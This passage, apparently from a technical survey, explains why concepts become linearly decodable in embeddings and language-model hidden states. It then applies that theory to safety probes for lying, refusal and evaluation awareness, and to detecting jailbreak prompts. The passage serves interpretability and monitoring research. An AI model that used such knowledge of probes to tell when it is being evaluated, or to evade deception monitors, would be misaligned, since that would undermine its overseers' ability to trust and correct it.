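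### Uneven word vectors

The assumption of even spread is the easiest to dispute. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional word2vec vectors on Wikipedia text and found that nearly all of them point in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone. The second set of vectors, which word2vec uses for neighbouring words, points the opposite way. The cone narrowed as they increased the number of false word pairs used in training. GloVe vectors did not form a cone.

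That last result suggests that the cone comes from the training method and has little to do with language. The cone is also less harmful than it seems, because adding the same vector *m* to every word vector leaves every probability P(*i* | *c*) unchanged. Doing so multiplies each exp(*v*ᵢ · *c*) and the normaliser by the same factor, exp(*m · c*), which cancels. We can therefore subtract the shared vector before checking whether the rest is spread evenly. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted it, agreement with human ratings of word similarity hardly changed, falling from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and rising from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

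Arora and colleagues also point out that they don't need perfectly random vectors, so words can still form clusters. The normaliser has to be nearly constant for most topics, and no direction may be too weak compared with the others. They checked the second condition by dividing the quadratic mean of the singular values by the smallest singular value. This ratio would be 1 if all directions were equally strong. It was 1.4 for GloVe, about 3 for their own vectors and for skip-gram, and 10.1 for another version of word2vec.

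This reply justifies the formula for PMI as an approximation, but it doesn't help predict which concepts an embedding represents. In a perfectly even embedding, every direction would account for the same share of the co-occurrence table, and no concept would take priority over another, but the eigenvalues of real tables differ greatly.

### The best guess of the topic

We can also use the random-walk model to infer a sentence's topic from its words. Suppose the topic vector *c* stays fixed throughout the sentence. The log-probability of the sentence is then the sum of *v*ᵢ · *c* over its words, minus a constant. The unit vector that maximises this sum points in the same direction as the sum of the word vectors, so the best estimate of the topic is the average word vector, rescaled to length one.

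A plain average works poorly, because words like "the" appear whatever the topic is. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, therefore let a word arise in two ways. With probability α, the writer picks it by its overall frequency P(*i*), regardless of the topic. Otherwise the topic determines it as before:

P(*i* | *c*) = α P(*i*) + (1 − α) exp(*v*ᵢ · *c*) / Z.

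They take the logarithm and approximate it by a straight line around *c* = 0. The slope for word *i* is

*v*ᵢ × [ (1 − α)/Z ] / [ α P(*i*) + (1 − α)/Z ] = *v*ᵢ × *a* / ( P(*i*) + *a* ), with *a* = (1 − α) / (αZ).

The estimated topic is then proportional to the weighted sum

Σᵢ *a* / ( P(*i*) + *a* ) × *v*ᵢ.

With *a* = 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of 0.02, while a word that appears once in a million words gets 0.999. These weights resemble TF-IDF and are close to what word2vec does when it randomly skips frequent words during training. Arora and colleagues also correct for a direction that all sentences share, which often relates to grammar. They estimate this direction as the first principal component of many sentence vectors and remove it from each vector.

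They tested the method by comparing the similarity of sentence vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences were. On the 2014 edition of a standard benchmark, plain averages of GloVe vectors correlated with the ratings at 0.54, and TF-IDF weighting raised this to 0.64. The new weights together with the subtraction reached 0.69. Two recurrent neural networks trained on labelled paraphrases reached 0.52 and 0.60.

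Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov (2020), in *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings*, accept that the method works but dispute its derivation. Their best point is that the derivation uses a straight-line approximation that holds only for *c* near zero, then requires *c* to have length one. At that length *v*ᵢ · *c* typically has a size of about 1, which isn't small. They also argue that the best values of *a*, between 0.0001 and 0.001, force α so close to 1 that the topic hardly matters. This argument seems to contain an algebra mistake. By the definition of *a*, (1 − α)/α equals *a*Z, and Z is at least the size of the vocabulary. For 100,000 words the ratio is therefore at least 10, which puts α below 0.1 and leaves more than 90% of words to the topic. In their own experiments, the weighted average still beat the plain average after they subtracted the shared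 direction from both, so the experiments support the weights better than the derivation does.

### What an average loses

"Alice deceived Bob" and "Bob deceived Alice" contain the same words, so their word vectors have the same average, weighted or not, and no probe on that average can distinguish who deceived whom.

Negation is a subtler problem, because "not" does change the average, but it adds the same vector to every sentence's sum. Suppose a linear probe scores a true statement higher than a false one of equal length. Inserting "not" into both leaves the first statement ranked higher, although it is now the false one. The probe can learn that a sentence contains "not", but it can't learn that "not" reverses the meaning of the rest.

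Averaged word vectors retain topic, tone and anything else that shows in word choice. A probe that clearly beats a baseline of averaged input vectors must therefore be using word order, grammar or some other way the words combine. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) extends the random-walk model to include syntax and derives a richer way of combining words.

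### Words with several meanings

Static embeddings also lose the difference between the senses of a word. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, yet it has only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, show what that vector is. In a version of the random-walk model where some topics are more common than others, a word's vector is approximately a linear function of the average vector of its surrounding text, and the function is the same for every word. If a word has two senses that occur *f*₁ and *f*₂ times, its surrounding text is a mixture in those proportions, and so is its vector:

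*v* ≈ *f*₁/(*f*₁ + *f*₂) × *v*(sense 1) + *f*₂/(*f*₁ + *f*₂) × *v*(sense 2).

To test the first step, they fitted the linear function on two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining words. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real vectors, where 1 means the same direction. To test the formula for senses, they merged random pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the embedding. With 1,000 merged pairs, GloVe's vectors for the merged words had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted mixtures. The similarity fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when most of the vocabulary was ambiguous.

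The formula implies that a word's other senses dilute a concept direction in its vector. If only a tenth of the word's uses carry the sense that marks the concept, that sense makes up only a tenth of the mixture. Tsatsos's test prompts include "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". The static vector for "kill" is the same in both, but the hidden states at the word can differ.

### The output layer of a language model

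A language model's last layer has the same exponential form as the random-walk model. The hidden state *h* takes the place of the topic *c*, and the output vectors *u* take the place of the word vectors:

P(*y* | text) = exp( *u*(*y*) · *h* ) / Z(*h*).

The network computes *h* from the whole preceding text in order, so *h* can represent much more than an average. Nor do we need the normaliser to be constant, because it cancels when we compare two words. As with "queen" and "king" earlier, the log-odds of two possible next words *y* and *y*′ are ( *u*(*y*) − *u*(*y*′) ) · *h*. For two texts with hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂, subtracting one set of log-odds from the other gives

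change in log-odds = ( *u*(*y*) − *u*(*y*′) ) · ( *h*₁ − *h*₂ ).

Suppose "idiot" is a thousandth as likely as "colleague" after a polite text and a hundredth as likely after a hostile text on the same subject. The log-odds of "idiot" against "colleague" are then higher by log 10, or about 2.3, after the hostile text. If hostility produces the same rise whether the subject is football or tax law, then (*u*(idiot) − *u*(colleague)) · (*h*₁ − *h*₂) is 2.3 for both subjects, where *h*₁ is the hidden state after the hostile text and *h*₂ the one after the polite text. The difference between the two hidden states therefore has the same component along *u*(idiot) − *u*(colleague) for both subjects.

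Each further pair of words adds another equation if the concept always changes the log-odds between them by the same amount. A pair adds no such equation if the change reverses direction between subjects. Once the differences between the paired words' output vectors span all *d* dimensions, the equations determine *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the concept shifts the hidden state of every text by the same vector. If they span fewer dimensions, part of the shift is the same for every text and the rest can vary with the subject.

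A constant shift is still not enough for a good probe, since a probe has to score texts that don't come in matched pairs, and a text's subject also changes the log-odds of "idiot" and "colleague", regardless of hostility. If this variation is normal, a shift of 2.3 gives an AUC of 0.95 when the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.63 when it is 5. Adding up 25 word pairs with the same shift and unrelated variation of this size brings the AUC back to 0.95, because the shift grows 25 times and the noise only 5 times. Combining many weak markers therefore helps here too, as long as their other sources of variation are different.

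*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) generalizes this link. It treats concepts as latent variables, which are unobserved properties of a text that influence its words, and argues that the hidden state is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of their values given the text. A logistic regression probe would then have the ideal form, because its score estimates the log-odds of a concept. The argument still assumes the output formula, and also that the output vectors vary enough to distinguish the concepts.

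### Tasks that next-word probabilities can solve

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) begins with classification. To decide whether a film review is positive, we could check whether ":)" or ":(" is more likely to come next. We could also append "This movie is" to the review and compare the probabilities of "good" and "boring". Both methods give some words positive weights and others negative weights, then add up the weighted probabilities.

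They call a task natural if this kind of sum solves it. More precisely, a task is (τ, *B*)-natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities, with no weight larger than *B*, has a classification loss of at most τ. Suppose that a language model's prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, and that the texts of the task make up a fraction γ of the training distribution. The same kind of classifier on the model's own probabilities then has a loss of at most

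τ + √( 2 *B*² ε / γ ).

ε is smaller for better language models. *B* is small when the telling words are likely to come next, which is why adding a prompt helps. γ is small for rare kinds of text, which weakens the guarantee because all the model's errors might fall on those texts.

The bound is too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee. If the telling words together have a probability of 10%, the weights must be around 10 to produce a score of 1. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the second term alone is 1.4, which is more than the hinge loss of 1 for a classifier that always outputs zero. For a realistic γ, the bound is far worse. The theorem is more useful for identifying the relevant corpus statistic, which is how much the concept changes the probabilities of the words that come next. The words already in the text matter only through their effect on those probabilities.

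A probe usually takes the hidden state as input, which has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. Saunshi and colleagues therefore consider the average of the output vectors weighted by each word's predicted probability, Σ P(*y* | *h*) *u*(*y*). They prove the same bound for this average when the classifier's weight for each word is a linear function of that word's output vector. The average is also the gradient of log Z(*h*). If log Z(*h*) is quadratic in *h*, its gradient is linear in *h*, so any linear classifier on the average is also a linear classifier on the hidden state. log Z(*h*) would be approximately quadratic if the output vectors had a Gaussian distribution, and a quadratic function closely fit log Z(*h*) in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

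The linear relation itself held only weakly. The best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the squared size of the average unexplained, depending on the dataset. The accuracies of linear classifiers on GPT-2 show how much this matters in practice:

| What the classifier reads | Film-review sentiment (2 classes) | News topic (4 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, 768 numbers | 87.5% | 90.7% |
| Average output vector of the predicted words, 768 numbers | 83.3% | 84.6% |
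| Probabilities of at most 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| Random projection of all word probabilities, 768 numbers | 67.5% | 58.5% |

The probabilities of about thirty words classify text almost as well as the average output vector, and for sentiment they come within five percentage points of the hidden state (85.4% against 89.4% with a prompt added). Much of what a probe detects for sentiment and news topics is therefore a shift in probability toward a small set of next words. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the remaining gap. These two concepts are also favourable cases, because ordinary words name their classes.

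### Matched log-odds and gradient descent

The log-odds derivation assumes a concept with a constant tilt. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked whether linear directions need such a strong condition. In their simplified model of language, a text and its next word both depend on a list of yes-or-no concepts. The text settles some of them and leaves others open, while each word corresponds to one complete set of yes-or-no values. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, and the next word, "king" or "queen", settles gender too.

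Their first theorem concerns texts that leave a concept open. It assumes that the log-odds between two words that differ only in gender are the same after every such text and for every such pair of words. Then ( *u*(king) − *u*(queen) ) · *h* equals ( *u*(man) − *u*(woman) ) · *h* for all these hidden states, so the two differences between output vectors agree in every direction that the hidden states span. The assumption holds if concepts are independent, and the result is close to the equal-ratio condition for analogies in static embeddings. Concepts are rarely independent in real text. For example, the odds of "king" against "queen" vary with the century and the country under discussion.

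Their second argument concerns texts that settle the concept. After a text that has made the ruler's gender clear, the wrong word should have a probability of zero. Softmax can't output zero, so training goes on pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" apart. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training. If *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the hidden states for the two values of the concept and Δ is the difference between the output vectors of a pair of words, the loss for that pair is

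exp(−Δ · *h*₊) + exp(Δ · *h*₋).

All word pairs have the same loss and differ only in their starting points. As Δ grows without limit, the starting point matters less, and gradient descent turns every Δ toward the direction that separates *h*₊ from *h*₋ by the widest margin. The Δs therefore become parallel, even if the pairs' log-odds never matched. If the hidden states are trained at the same time, and all the vectors start orthogonal and equal in length, the difference between the hidden states also turns toward this direction.

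Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, obtains a similar division for a whole training set, with the hidden states fixed. "She is excellent at her role as a" might precede "doctor" or "lawyer" with different frequencies, but never "run". If the hidden states have enough dimensions, gradient descent makes the score differences between words that do follow a context match their log-odds. It also keeps lowering the scores of words that never follow, without limit, in the direction that separates them from the others by the widest margin. Two kinds of corpus statistics affect the geometry: the relative frequencies of the words that follow each context, and the list of words that never do. The second kind is hard to define for large language models, because most long contexts occur only once and so have only one word that follows them.

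Jiang and colleagues simulated languages with three to seven concepts, random dependencies between them and random probabilities. The differences for the same concept were almost parallel, with average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00, although the set-up did not force the log-odds to match. Different concepts were nearly at right angles, even when they were statistically dependent. In these simulations each concept could have its own dimension, unlike the words in Prieto and colleagues' compressed autoencoder.

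Jiang and colleagues then tested Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. For pairs of languages such as French and Spanish, they averaged the difference between the model's hidden states for book passages in the two languages. They compared this average with 27 directions, each the average difference between the model's output vectors for pairs of words, such as French words and their Spanish translations. The French–Spanish difference in hidden states aligned best with closely related directions, as the theory predicts. The cosine similarities were well below those in the simulations, which they attribute partly to concepts that need more than one dimension.

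The choice of language is about the easiest case possible, because changing from French to Spanish shifts the probability of nearly every likely next word, and does so in the same way on every subject. The log-odds derivation therefore already predicts a strong direction. The theory also requires every word to reveal the value of every concept, but no pair of English words differs only in whether the speaker is sincere. The argument from gradient descent doesn't apply to concepts like sincerity, because there are no word pairs to align.

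### Variables that no word count shows

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) notes that earlier theories lack a common framework for what token prediction identifies, how representations encode it and what follows for different tasks. Their exact results also cover only the last layer or models much simpler than a transformer. Hidden states in earlier layers are still changed by later ones, and no formula ties them directly to word probabilities.

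The transformer also computes things that a table of word pairs leaves out. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* gives an exact decomposition that shows how much is missing. If *x*ₜ is the next word and the words before it are *x*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ₋₂ and so on, then

log P(*x*ₜ | text) = log P(*x*ₜ) + PMI(*x*ₜ; *x*ₜ₋₁) + PMI(*x*ₜ; *x*ₜ₋₂ | *x*ₜ₋₁) + …

The first term is the word's overall frequency, and the second is the ordinary PMI with the word just before it. Each later term goes back one more word and measures what that word adds, given the words after it. These conditional terms depend on three words, then four, and eventually on the whole text.

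Conditional PMI can contain all the information that predicts the next word. Suppose a text has two words, each independently "red" or "blue" with equal probability, and the next word is "same" if they match and "different" if they don't. Each colour appears equally often before "same" and "different", so the ordinary PMI between a colour and the next word is always zero. The conditional PMI between the second colour and the correct next word, given the first colour, is log 2. An embedding built from the pair counts has no direction for matching, and no weighted average of the two words' embeddings can separate matches from mismatches linearly. A language model that predicts the next word correctly must compute whether the colours match. Its final hidden state separates the two cases linearly, because the output layer scores each word by its inner product with that state.

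The model trained on Othello games is a larger example. The colour of a square depends on the order of all the moves so far, so move counts can't determine it. Yet Lee and colleagues describe accurate linear probes that read the fourth of seven layers, well before the output formula applies. The truth of a statement might also be a computed variable of this kind. Such a variable still has to affect the words that follow, or next-word training wouldn't lead the model to compute it. But the effect may appear only after particular combinations of earlier words, in which case counts of word pairs would average it out.

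## What the theories predict for safety concepts, and what would test them

Researchers developed these theories for attributes such as gender and geography, but the mathematics applies to any property of a text that changes which words appear in it. We can therefore measure the features of training text that should make a concept linearly decodable and compare them with probe accuracy. These features are how many words the concept affects and how strongly, how common it is, how long it lasts within a document, how independently of other concepts it varies, and whether its values form a pair, a scale or a cycle.

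### What to count in a corpus

The counting requires a public corpus and a sample of its documents labelled for the concept, preferably by people, because a classifier that labels texts by their vocabulary would make any concept seem to have a distinctive vocabulary. The counting is routine. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* computed word frequencies and the PMI of two- and three-word sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then trained probes to recover these numbers from the hidden states of Pythia, a family of open models.

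The eigenvalue of a concept is roughly the sum of its squared tilts. If word *i* has frequency *p*₁ in texts with the concept and *p*₀ in an equally large sample without it, its tilt is

*s*ᵢ = ( *p*₁ − *p*₀ ) / ( *p*₁ + *p*₀ ).

Squaring these estimates inflates the sum, because chance alone adds about 1/*n* for each word that occurs *n* times in the two samples together. With 10,000 words that each occur 100 times, chance adds about 100, while the thousand words with a tilt of 0.2 in the earlier example add only 40. One remedy is to split the documents into two halves, estimate every tilt in each half, and add up the products of the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. For a language model, we should also count the words that come after the concept has become apparent.

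The formula *N s*² assumes that half of all texts have the concept. If a fraction *p* of texts have it, and it multiplies the frequency of word *i* by 1 + *t*ᵢ, the same algebra gives an eigenvalue of approximately

λ ≈ *p* (1 − *p*) Σ *t*ᵢ².

A concept found in 1% of texts must therefore triple a word's frequency (*t* = 2) to contribute about 0.04, the same as a concept found in half of texts with a tilt of 0.2. Labelling a random sample of documents gives an estimate of *p*.

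Persistence matters because two marker words become associated only if the concept is still present when the second one appears. Hostility may last for a whole comment, while a false statement may be over in a dozen words. Suppose the concept's value is redrawn at random every 20 words on average. The association between markers *k* words apart then shrinks by a factor of 0.95ᵏ. Averaged over the next five words, 86% of the association remains, but over the next hundred only 19% does. We can measure persistence by counting how much more often than chance one marker follows another at each distance.

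Concepts that usually occur together are hard to separate. If two concepts affect different words, have the same eigenvalue λ, and have correlation ρ across texts, their sum has eigenvalue λ(1 + ρ) and their difference has eigenvalue λ(1 − ρ). With λ = 40 and ρ = 0.9, these are 76 and 4. The embedding gets a direction for texts that have both concepts, but the direction that tells them apart falls below the noise limit of about 20 calculated earlier. To estimate ρ, we can label the same documents for both concepts and count the four combinations. We should also check that a concept affects the same words when the other is held fixed.

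We can find the concept's shape by sorting the texts by value and comparing the groups' word frequencies. If the concept is a scale, groups should become less similar the further apart their values are. If the last group resembles the first, the concept is cyclic and needs at least two directions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also describes work by Nava and Wyart on hierarchies, which links the eigenvalues of the co-occurrence table to an ordering of categories from broad to fine.

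### Predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the theories and from guesses about the counts, and they do not appear in the papers that proposed the theories. Some of the probing results came out before these predictions and could have influenced them, so agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

| Concept | Expected corpus statistics | Prediction | What would contradict it |
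|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Strong tilts in many words, often lasting a whole comment | Decodable early, and from words alone | Word counts near chance on ordinary comments |
| Moral wrongness and emotion | Moderate tilts in many words | Decodable early, and largely from words alone | A direction that appears only late in training |
| Truth of common facts | No vocabulary of its own | Decodable later, with word counts near chance | Averaged static embeddings that separate true from false |
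| Lying | Different words in different situations | Several directions that transfer poorly to one another | One direction that works for every kind of lie |
| Refusal | Few assistant-style refusals in pretraining text | Weak before post-training | An equally strong direction in a base model |
| Evaluation awareness | Strong correlation with the format of exams and benchmarks | Probes that respond to the format | A probe that works equally well once formats are balanced |

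"Early" here means early in training and, with less support from the theories, in the first layers of the network. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* cites an analytical result that corpus averages drive the first stages of learning in transformers. The Pythia study follows 12 linguistic concepts through 19 checkpoints, from training step 1 to step 143,000. For categories such as parts of speech, the alignment between the training gradient and the concept's directions mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. Repeating the analysis with toxicity and truth would show whether toxicity comes before truth.

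*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives "The world is flat" as an example of a sentence whose truth value static embeddings can't represent. None of its words marks it as false. Pair counts contain some relevant information, since "Paris" appears near "France" more often than near "Italy". But that association corresponds to the inner product of the two word vectors, which no weighted sum of the vectors can reproduce. A transformer has to compare the words before it can store the result along a direction, so truth should become decodable later than toxicity.

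The prediction about refusal depends on when developers collected the training text. Recent web pages contain many chatbot transcripts, so a new base model may have been trained on many refusals.

### Results that would count against the theories

It would count against the theories if a linear probe robustly decoded a concept that doesn't shift word frequencies and whose texts don't cluster by the words they use. It would also count against them if no linear probe could find a concept that broadly shifts word frequencies. A defender could dismiss the first result by saying that the transformer computed the concept from combinations of words. Because that defence could excuse any such result, we should accept it only if the concept changes which words follow in at least some contexts, which we can also check by counting.

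A test with many concepts would be more convincing than any single case. Braun studied 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of assistants and found that some separate much better than others in the model's hidden states. Researchers could compute the corpus statistics for all 36 concepts and use them to rank the concepts before looking at the probe results. A rank correlation above about 0.33 would then be significant at the 5% level. They would need a different model, because the training text of Llama 2 7B Chat, which Braun used, isn't public.

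### XORs of arbitrary features

The exclusive or (XOR) of two features is present when exactly one of them is. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024), a forum post, provides an apparent counterexample to the theories. Marks took statements about which country a city is in, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" has no obvious use in predicting text, and there is no reason to expect it to change how often any words appear. If the hidden state had only one direction for each feature, the four combinations would form the corners of a parallelogram, and a linear probe could get at most three of them right, or 75%. Linear probes for this XOR on Llama-2-13B were perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements.

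Marks found this hard to reconcile with the fact that probes often work on new kinds of data. To see the problem, write the features as *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, so that their product *ab* represents the XOR. Suppose that the hidden state is

*h* = α *a* *v*₁ + β *b* *v*₂ + γ *ab* *v*₃,

where *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are perpendicular vectors of length one. If *b* is always +1 in the training data, a difference-of-means probe for *a* points along α*v*₁ + γ*v*₃, and its score on a new text is (α² + γ² *b*) *a*. When *b* changes to −1, the score becomes (α² − γ²) *a*. This is zero if the XOR is as strong as the feature itself, so any attribute that happened to be constant in training could ruin the probe.

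A weaker XOR reduces the score much less when *b* changes. If γ is half of α, the score keeps its sign and 60% of its size. Marks's plots fit this explanation, because the single features appeared in the first and third principal components, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards.

Commenters on the post also questioned how general the finding is. One tested the XOR of the speaker's name and the sentiment of product reviews in another model. Probes for the single features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached only 75%, which a probe for "at least one of the two" would also achieve. Another commenter proved that XORs of many features can't all be linearly decodable, because reading every possible XOR of *n* features takes at least 2^(*n*/2) dimensions. The 5,120 dimensions of Llama-2-13B's hidden states are therefore enough for at most 24 features.

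XORs may be a by-product of other computations. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was no longer readable, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain why it was readable before. One reply suggests that the network processes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads. A probe can detect any such systematic difference.

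*Compressed Computation* (2025) works out a similar mechanism in a toy network trained to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. Each neuron gives every input a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25, apparently at random, and outputs zero if the weighted total is negative. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four types, and any yes-or-no function of the pair, including XOR, can be written as a weighted sum of their outputs. But XOR needs larger readout weights, whose squares add up to about 267 in the worked example, compared with 46 for a single input. A probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights will therefore tend to pick out the single input rather than the XOR.

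XORs therefore refute the simplest form of the prediction, that a concept with no vocabulary has no readable direction, but not predictions about which directions are strong. They also show that high accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind is a poor test of the theories, because non-linear layers can make many functions of two clear features readable. More informative tests would measure how much the hidden states vary along the direction, how many examples the probe needs, and whether the probe still works when other features change.

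### Random labels, word counts and new formats

The control tasks mentioned earlier check how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes one for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained a second probe to predict these tags, which it can do only by memorising each word's tag. They call the difference between the two probes' accuracies selectivity. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

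Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate on the real tags than probes on the first, at 96.6%, but their selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on random labels reflects only what the probe has learned, not what the representation contains. Its own prompting method had the lowest selectivity of the methods compared, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the hidden states, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity. Either way, a control for a safety concept needs to assign random labels to whatever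 the probe could memorise, such as each statement's city or each prompt's template.

For the lexical baseline on XSTest, Tsatsos tried single words, words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and text length alone, all with the same data splits as the probe. The character sequences did best. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), simple classifiers that count words and word pairs identified malicious prompts with 84% to 100% accuracy.

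Lee and Kondor made the comparison harder by removing every test text that contained any of the 50 most predictive words. For film-review sentiment, the AUC of word counts fell from 0.85 to 0.70, while the AUC of a probe transferred from another model fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. They couldn't run this test for jailbreaks, because every positive example contained at least one of the words.

Probes should also work on formats absent from their training data. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) tests on each of seven safety benchmarks after training on the other six. This is stricter than a random split because examples from the same benchmark often share a template. Under the corpus theories, a probe should transfer better when the concept makes similar words more or less likely in both formats, so more overlap in these words should predict a smaller drop in accuracy.

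### Edits that change only a nuisance

Klein (2026) explains in *Decodability Is Not Validity* why accuracy can't establish what a probe measures. Suppose a concept *T* and a nuisance *N*, an unwanted attribute that may be correlated with *T*, each take the value 0 or 1. The scores *T* and *T* + 0.5*N* both rank every text with the concept above every text without it, so both have an AUC of 1, but only the second changes when *N* changes. Klein tests real probes by editing their input.

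In one of the four main settings, the concept is a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, and the nuisance is the opinion of the food. Human writers or a language model edited each text to change only the nuisance. Two language models checked the edits and jointly accepted between 41% and 93%, depending on the setting. For each setting, Klein trained 70 types of standard linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and measured how far the edits moved the probes' scores. A value of 0 means no net change, and 1 means a change as large as the average gap in scores between texts with and without the concept.

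The table gives the ranges for Qwen probes whose AUC was within 0.01 of the best. In the correlated training data, the concept and the nuisance agreed in 90% of texts, and in the balanced data they agreed in half.

| Concept | Nuisance | Correlated training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | Within ±0.08 |
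| Negative product review | First-person words | 0.11 to 0.25 | Within ±0.08 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | Within ±0.08 |

Probes with nearly the same AUC can differ several-fold in how much they respond to the nuisance. Among competitive probes trained on correlated data, the rank correlation between AUC and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had median effects of only 0.01 to 0.06.

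The last two rows are the most relevant to corpus statistics. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. If probes only reflected the correlations in ordinary text, they should respond more to negation than to first-person words. But after training with the same artificial correlation, the probes had a median sensitivity of 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Corpus statistics may determine which directions exist in the hidden states, but the labelled examples strongly affect which mixture of them the probe uses.

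Balancing the training data removed most of the effect, but removed less of it for restaurant reviews. In those reviews, the directions for food and service overlap (cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.83). This overlap approximately predicted the remaining sensitivity of the difference-of-means probes, with an average error of 0.11. Co-occurrence theories would predict the overlap, because people praise food and service with many of the same words.

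Klein also chose probes by their AUC on texts where the concept and the nuisance disagree, instead of by their overall AUC. For service opinions in Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54. Adding probes that first remove the nuisance direction lowered it to 0.34. Both changes lowered AUC by about 0.01. The method requires labels for the nuisance, so it protects only against nuisances that someone has thought of. For evaluation awareness, an obvious nuisance is format, and a suitable edit would put a real user's question into the layout of a benchmark. But such edits are difficult to check. Two other language models flagged 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact.

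## Factual relations and calendar months

Researchers have both counted the words in the training text and measured the geometry inside the model for two kinds of concept: factual relations, such as which city is the capital of which country, and ordered sets of words, such as the months. Neither is a safety concept, but together they offer the most direct check of the theories so far. The results seem to conflict. How often two words occur together predicts linearity well for facts, but researchers can delete every such co-occurrence for months and still get the same geometry.

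### Linear maps from a subject to its answer

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let *s* be the hidden state at "France" in a middle layer, and *o* the last-layer state from which the model predicts "Paris". Many non-linear layers lie between the two. A linear relational embedding, which Hernandez and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, replaces them all with one formula for the whole relation:

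*o* ≈ β *W s* + *b*.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, estimate *W* and *b* from eight example subjects. For each subject, they compute the derivatives of the output with respect to the entries of *s*, then average them across the eight subjects to get *W*. The factor β sets how much weight the subject gets relative to the constant *b*, which is the same for every country.

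There are two ways to score the formula. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which it gives the same top answer as the full model. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, this was 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for the fathers of famous people. Causality tests the formula in reverse. To make the model answer "Rome" for France, we calculate the change in *s* that should turn one output into the other,

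Δ*s* = *W*⁺ ( *o*(Rome) − *o*(Paris) ),

where *W*⁺ is an approximate inverse of *W*. We then add Δ*s* to the hidden state at "France" and let the rest of the network run as usual. Causality is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer. It is a stricter test than probe accuracy, because it requires the model to use the direction.

### Counting subjects and objects

*The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models* is the 2024 workshop version of a study that Merullo and colleagues published in full in 2025. They measured causality for 25 relations in three models and compared it with counts from each model's training text. The training batches for OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B are public, so the researchers could count how often each subject and object had occurred together by any point in training. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters,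 they counted co-occurrences in its training corpus, the Pile.

Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the frequencies of the single terms. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times for GPT-J, 2,000 times for OLMo-7B and 4,400 times for OLMo-1B. It made no difference when in training a relation reached that count. OLMo-7B showed the same pattern after 41 billion tokens, early in its training.

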